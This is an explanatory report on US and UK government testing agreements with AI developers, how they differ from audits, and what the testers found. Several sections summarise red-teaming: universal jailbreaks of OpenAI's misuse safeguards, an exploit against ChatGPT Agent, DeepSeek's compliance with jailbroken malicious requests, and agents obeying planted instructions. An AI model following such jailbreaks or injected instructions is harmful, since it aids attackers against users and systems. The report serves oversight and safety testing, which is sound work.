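# Government testing agreements with AI developers, and whether they can serve as audits

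## What is a government testing agreement, and how does it differ from an audit?

A government testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement in which an AI developer gives a government body access to a model for testing before release, after release, or both. The testers measure, for example, how much the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and how well the developer's safeguards prevent it from giving that help. They report their findings to the developer and other parts of government, but the developer largely decides what happens next.

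An auditor judges evidence against criteria set in advance, then signs a formal opinion that outsiders can rely on. Neither of the two main government testing bodies has that job.

### The testing bodies and their names

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI's duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, helping industry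 write voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It has no tie to a standards body. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) limited its role from the start, stating that the institute "is not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one.

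Both bodies have changed their names, which can make older documents confusing. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In his press statement, published by the Commerce Department, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been imposed in the name of national security. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISI remains the convenient name because the agreements announced in May 2026 and most of the centre's published work use it.

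UK AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the institute's staff worked on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on free speech or on what counts as bias. He presented these as the priorities the team had always had, but the institute's founding paper listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, as one of four priorities for early testing.

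### Evaluation, audit, certification, approval and supervision

People who write about AI oversight use these five words loosely, and the most settled definitions come from outside the field. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish many of the world's technical standards. Their *Conformity assessment* (2020) sets out a shared vocabulary for checking products and organisations. In it, "conformity assessment" means showing whether something meets stated requirements.

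An evaluation is a measurement. The nearest ISO/IEC term is testing, which means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory measures the lead in a sample of tap water and reports a number, but someone else sets the limit for how much lead is too much. The UK government similarly described AI evaluations as thorough assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, and warned that they may not reveal the limits of what a system can do or assure anyone that its safeguards work.

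ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils requirements set in advance. That definition is broad enough for a company to audit itself. Financial audits, such as the yearly audit of a listed company's accounts, are stricter. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. *AS 1000* (2024), its standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, requires the auditor to be independent of the company "both in fact and in appearance" and to finish with a report that either expresses an opinion or states that no opinion is possible. For AI, the relevant kind of audit is this stricter one, an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a formal opinion that others may rely on.

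Certification is a body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by a third party, which is independent of the provider and has no interest in using what is being certified. A food producer, for example, can obtain a certificate under ISO 22000, the food safety management standard. *What is certification?* (2021), a page by the IAF, the former international association for accreditation, lists this scheme among several others. The certifier can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Losing a certificate hurts a company when its customers, its contracts or the law require one.

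Approval is permission from a public authority that a company needs before it can lawfully sell a product. For example, a company with a new prescription medicine has to persuade the authority to approve it before pharmacies can sell it.

Supervision is the continuing examination of a firm by a public authority that can order changes. Bank supervision is the standard example. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* explains that regulation sets the rules banks must follow. No set of rules can anticipate every risk, so supervisors also assess how well each bank manages the risks it takes. Examiners do not run banks, according to the Chicago Fed's *About Banking Supervision*, but they require a bank to take corrective action when it manages its risks badly or lacks sufficient resources.

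The same test result can stay in a laboratory's files, or it can become evidence for an auditor, grounds for a certificate, part of an application for approval, or the reason an examiner orders a bank to change its practices. These uses differ in the criteria people apply to the result and in the powers those people hold.

AI researchers have not settled on one meaning of "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes private audits of the leading developers, uses the word for rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's safety and security claims or evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, in both cases with deep access to non-public information. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) limits "audit" to examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations that also cover the process behind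 it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive and backward-looking. A government test of a model would come close to an audit in this narrower sense, but would be only one part of an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the word. Their usage is closer to that of accountants and to the distinction that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, draws between measuring what a model does and checking whether claims about it hold. The survey classes audit and certification as ways of checking claims.

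Government testers also fit awkwardly into ISO/IEC's idea of a third party. ISO/IEC class government purchasing organisations, and even regulators that protect consumers, as second parties because they represent the people who use a product. CAISI does some work of this kind under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. NIST has announced that the memorandum is meant to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. In that role CAISI looks more like an expert adviser to a large customer than like a certifier. Its work may be just as rigorous, but it helps the government decide whether to buy rather than giving everybody else assurance, as a certificate would.

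### The model and the product

A model is the trained system itself. A product is what people use, and it includes the model, its safeguards, the tools it can operate, the interface, and any later updates from the developer. Several products can use the same model. For example, a model may only be able to write text in a chat application, but be able to run commands on the user's computer in a programming tool.

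Testers therefore have to say which of the two they examined. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI staff can thoroughly evaluate capabilities and risks. This is a sensible way to find out what the model could do in the worst case, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. But ordinary customers don't use the model in that form, so the results don't show how the finished product behaves. Tests of the safeguards provide more information about the product, but the developer can change the safeguards soon after the test.

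The gap widens over time. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep adding features and new ways for models to act on their own, so an assessment made at a single point, such as just before release, can quickly go out of date. They write that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose attaching conditions to every finding and retiring it when those conditions no longer hold. Older fields similarly repeat checks systematically to keep a statement of conformity valid, a practice ISO/IEC call surveillance.

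Even an audit of the whole product may be too narrow, because thieves can steal a model that no customer has ever used, and a developer's staff can use a model inside the company long before its release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the organisation too, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

### Five questions for comparing regimes

The names of these arrangements are a poor guide to how much force they have. Five questions get closer to it:

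1. Who can compel access to the thing under examination?
2. Against what standard do the examiners judge it?
3. Who learns the result?
4. What must follow from a bad result?
5. Who can enforce that consequence?

The fourth question depends on the difference between a finding and a trigger. A finding is any problem or result that a tester, auditor or examiner records. It becomes a trigger when a law or contract requires or empowers someone to act on it, so even an alarming finding may not be a trigger.

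For the annual audit of a company listed in the United States, all five questions have answers. Access begins with securities law, which requires the company to publish yearly financial statements audited by an independent accountant. The company can choose which auditor to hire, but it must hire one. During the audit, the auditor has leverage because the company needs the auditor's opinion. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence must either disclaim an opinion, which means stating that they cannot give one, or withdraw. A company that withholds its records therefore does not get the opinion the law requires. A testing agreement gives the government no such leverage, because the developer entered it by choice.

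A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and the auditor judges whether the statements give a fair picture, in all material respects, under the accounting rules that apply to the company. "Material" means, roughly, important enough to affect an investor's decision. The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Separate rules cover the auditor's own conduct, including competence, record-keeping and professional scepticism, which includes assuming neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

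A company publishes the auditor's report with its accounts, where anyone can read it. The readers the PCAOB has in mind are existing and potential shareholders, bondholders, lenders and other creditors, most of whom will never meet the auditor or see the evidence. By contrast, NIST's earlier agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

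An auditor can give an unqualified, or clean, opinion only with sufficient evidence that the accounts are fair. Otherwise the auditor must modify the opinion and state the reasons. The auditor cannot rewrite the accounts or stop the company from trading, and the heavier consequences of a bad result come from others who read the opinion.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, oversees the PCAOB and can take action against both companies and auditors. AS 1000 replaced a group of standards that the accountants' own professional institute had written, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). The PCAOB had adopted those standards in 2003 as an interim measure, but they stayed in place for about two decades.

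## What have developers and governments agreed to?

By May 2026, five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had agreed to let CAISI test their models. NIST announced the agreements without releasing their text, so outsiders know them only in outline.

### The American agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed what NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first agreements of their kind between the US government and industry. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. It is unclear from that wording whether smaller models or updates to existing models count.

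CAISI and the two companies later renegotiated these memoranda. NIST said in May 2026 that the new versions reflect CAISI's instructions from the commerce secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. A spokesperson described the two partnerships as "ongoing" and based on "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST did not list the changes, but the emphasis in its announcements moved from "AI safety research" in 2024 to "national security testing" in 2026. The deals survived the change of president, even though Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

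The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. When NIST announced them, it described all of CAISI's agreements together. They cover tests before and after release, as well as related research. They also support testing in classified environments, where staff with security clearances can work with secret information. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across government.

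NIST says in the announcement that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, but they have not necessarily promised to do so. It also lists "voluntary product improvements" among the things the agreements support, so a developer apparently does not have to fix a weakness that CAISI finds. The announcement does not specify who may see the results, whether CAISI may publish them, or whether the developer can object.

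### Legal form and the right to leave

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do without creating duties that a court would enforce, though individual terms can be binding, often those on confidentiality. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding agreements". That is a journalist's description, not a clause from the documents.

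The form of the three newer deals is less clear, because NIST calls them only "agreements". They may be memoranda too, or they may be cooperative research and development agreements, which federal laboratories often use for joint work with companies and which can bind both sides.

If the memoranda are as informal as Jackson reported, Anthropic or OpenAI could stop supplying models without breaching a contract, and CAISI could also stop testing them. NIST's May announcement mentions no notice period or penalty for withdrawing. Confirming this would require the text of the memoranda.

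### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, four weeks after the May agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up a second route for testing models before release, for their cyber capabilities only. In May, NIST had called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. The order instead put the new route under the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the US signals intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. These agencies only had to consult the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST.

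The order gave these agencies 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure how capable a model is in cyber operations.
2. They set a threshold on that benchmark. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The order contains no public definition beyond this.
3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
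4. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order elsewhere gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that need help.

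Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public release, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order's phrase "up to" sets no minimum, so a developer that hands over a model two days ahead would still fit the wording. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Congressional Research Service warns that the time may be too short for testers to identify the risks.

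The order is less clear about who makes the key decisions. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold, then says that the NSA director, after consulting other officials, shall make "such a determination". Read strictly, that phrase refers to determining the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes it to mean that the director both sets the standard and decides whether each model meets it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, instead wrote in a letter to two White House officials that the agencies determine the threshold and the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The letter appears in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

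Liu thinks nobody outside the deciding agencies can catch an error. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, because their contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, but points out that these centres already have the necessary contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

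The law firm Ropes & Gray draws attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered, and the public cannot comment on a draft, though it usually can when federal agencies write standards. This differs greatly from a financial audit, where an investor can look up the accounting rules behind the auditor's opinion. A hospital that learns that a model is "covered" cannot find out why.

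Section 3 attaches no consequence to a worrying result and expressly does not authorise any licensing requirement. Developers can also decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a possible gap in coverage. Those that take part may get closer help from defence and civilian agencies, but may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems also makes those systems a more attractive target for attack.

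Companies may find it hard to decline, even though the frameworks are voluntary. Ropes & Gray argue that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected standards of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. The Mondaq commentary makes a similar prediction. Lawyers wrote both soon after the order, before anyone could see how the government would treat a company that refused. Their predictions are plausible, but this kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a duty, because a company can resist it and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has worked.

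### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical terms to a "voluntary framework", including confidentiality, protection of intellectual property, limits on how the government may use a model, and precautions against theft or leaks by insiders. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House Moves Toward Voluntary AI Model Review Framework* (2026). So three of the companies whose models would be examined helped to edit the terms. That is normal for a negotiated agreement, but an audited company does not usually get to edit auditing standards in private.

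The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. An official told reporters that even when material is unclassified, that "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff reviewed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Companies that weren't invited did not learn what was in it. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026), citing three sources, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. The order did not require publication.

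*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. These models were less capable than the best American ones, which is a reason to examine them second. But a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more for such a model than for one that runs only on the developer's own servers.

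Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark than for the framework, because developers could train their models on published test questions and an attacker might learn from a detailed list of the skills that worry the NSA. These concerns apply less to the framework, which covers procedure, confidentiality and intellectual property.

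Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to certain exemptions. It sued on September 1. Explaining the case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement about the documents that month, but that the government then declined to produce the key ones.

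The refusal came in a letter of October 30. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. It had to supply an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the entries:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
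| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, 2026 | 7 pages | Privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 pages | National security, the same information-sharing law, and confidential business information |

Officials were naming trusted partners for early access to a covered model from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. The government said it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed them from among their own clients. This fits Allen's complaint that the government has a say in which customers get early access, but it does not establish the other part of the complaint, that the government decides which companies may release a model.

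When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government cited the draft executive order but withheld it. The national security exemption protects classified information, but the official's remark in August had seemed to imply that the framework was unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

### UK AISI's arrangements

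The British institute also relies on partnerships. In May 2026, Microsoft announced agreements with both the British and American institutes in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. It said the work would include testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety.

The British side of the deal goes beyond security. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, the partners will develop methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them, and will study how conversational AI systems interact with users in sensitive contexts. The institute calls this "two-way collaboration", a research partner's phrase that fits its need for a developer's cooperation to see a model before release.

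American policy may affect UK AISI's access to models. Four of CAISI's five partners are American companies, and the fifth, Google DeepMind, has an American owner. Under the order, developers and the US government together choose who gets early access to a covered model. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and that the UK had not responded to requests for comment. A British agreement might therefore promise early access to a model while the American framework reserves that access for others. It is not public whether either text addresses this conflict.

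### The testers' money, leadership and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Most of the developers that the two bodies test are in the United States, so CAISI is the more obvious body to test them, despite its smaller budget. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that makes this request may sincerely want a stronger tester, but it may also prefer a familiar, voluntary tester to an unfamiliar regulator.

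CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out after four days. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but still had not done so in early November.

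CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations. Budd's letter of June 30 refers to reports that CAISI had been told to stop. He asked the White House to let publication resume as far as possible, because outside researchers build on CAISI's work and because its reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd supports the NSA's role and the administration's security aims, so his objection is not simply partisan. The Associated Press reported in November that publication had not resumed.

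Control of the centre has moved towards the White House, although the centre still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

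Critics of this arrangement fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would do such work. The critics have not pointed to an altered finding, but outsiders would probably not notice one, because CAISI has stopped publishing and the benchmark and framework are secret. Cairncross's office also handled the draft framework and received the customer lists used to choose trusted partners, so testers who report to him would answer to an official with a stake in how well that process appears to work.

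Others argue that a small centre inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason: coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. The argument has some force, because CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything. Its findings matter only if someone with influence acts on them, and developers are more likely to respond to the White House than to NIST.

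The two arguments concern different uses of a test. If CAISI's job is to advise the president, working near him is an advantage, and a private report may be all he needs. If customers, insurers or foreign governments will rely on its findings, they need to know that neither the developer nor a politician could soften them. A government tester therefore needs to be independent not only of the company, as an auditor is, but also of its own government, which may have an interest in the result. UK AISI has more money and a steadier reputation than CAISI, but it is also part of a ministry and ultimately answers to a minister.

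## What do the testers do, and what have they found?

CAISI and UK AISI test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. When they find flaws in the safeguards, they often work with the developer to fix them. Capability tests produce scores, which mean little without something to compare them with.

### From access to report

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two bodies had tested their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and software for a user, and the August release of GPT-5.

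OpenAI gave the testers far more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards it had not yet released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, without some of the usual guardrails
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- the option of switching off some protections in order to test others separately

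It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access let a small team search much faster. Criminals would have none of these advantages, so they might not have been able to find the weaknesses that UK AISI found.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. OpenAI does not mention a pass mark, but it reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Universal jailbreaks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques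 and set off so many alerts that an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account first.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, using early access to learn how the system worked and then attacking the released version. Its staff found two new weaknesses that they first thought nobody could exploit. They then developed an attack that worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker impersonate users on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The attack relied partly on conventional software flaws, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

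Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it provided similar access. The testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses, and scores from the classifiers that detect jailbreaks. Both bodies tested these classifiers before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

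These accounts come from the companies being tested, which benefit from appearing open and responsive. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, and NIST credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". But both bodies referred readers to the companies' posts for the details, and those posts don't give success rates before and after the repairs, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved.

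Testers also tend to have less time than they had in the May-to-August project. CAISI and UK AISI once published a joint assessment of a model only a week after its release.

### Biology and chemistry

Public evidence on biological and chemical capabilities is thinner and older than the evidence on cyber capabilities. In its 2024 tests, UK AISI put more than 600 private, expert-written questions to five models, as Data Phoenix reported. Human experts answered the same questions with web search and up to an hour, and three of the models did about as well as they did. The questions tested knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon.

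Later that year, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes both tests and shows how the biological work has broadened. In October 2026, UK AISI examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools offers less protection than it seems to.

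### Cyber tests and Claude Mythos

Cyber tests come in two main forms. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many such steps. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

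In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did better when UK AISI tested it a month later.

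The testers have since used the range to test two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results for both and for the strongest American models.

| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, of 32 | Attempts that finished the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | None |
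| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Not given | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The range has no defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI cautioned that this result revealed little about the model's skill with industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in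 3 of 10 attempts.

The score also depends on how many tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, the testers allow. UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Someone who allowed more tokens might therefore get better results. In another study, UK AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the field appears to advance.

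That pace has repeatedly surprised the institute, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

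### Chinese models after release

Most of the detailed evaluations that CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 concern Chinese models. CAISI can test these models without an agreement because it can download their weights and run them on its own servers. The public therefore knows more about these tests than about CAISI's tests of companies that agreed to testing, although the evaluations of Chinese models include American models for comparison.

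The first large evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them.

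Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". The White House's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so the centre was evaluating competitors for a government with a stake in the outcome. That doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes it important for CAISI to publish its method.

CAISI's later reports explain the method well. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

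p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the test results, then converts ability into a score on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than 90% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. A single score makes models easy to compare but hides uneven abilities, since a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in cyber operations can score the same as one with the opposite profile.

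DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models about two months older, while CAISI put it about eight months behind. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. The gap may be larger on PortBench partly because it requires somewhat different skills, and partly because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Independent testing is especially useful here because a customer who read only DeepSeek's figures would have thought V4 much closer to the frontier.

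CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 8, three weeks after the model's release and after the first reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building such attacks without an openly malicious purpose.

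The settings strongly affect that comparison. To measure capabilities, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters that developers place around a model. To measure safeguards, it switched them back on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any such filters, as a user who downloads the model would run it. The safeguard test fairly compares what people get, but it is a poor way to tell which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. CAISI also warned that Z.ai's own online service might give different results, and that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. Its biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

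The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows what testers can do in a week. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on July 23, a few days before the weights were due to become public. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a selection of cyber tests and based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They labelled the results preliminary and gave that score a wider margin of error. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The testers put GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark at 24%, slightly above the figure CAISI had published two weeks earlier. They did not explain the change, so small gaps between models' scores deserve little weight.

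### Before and after release

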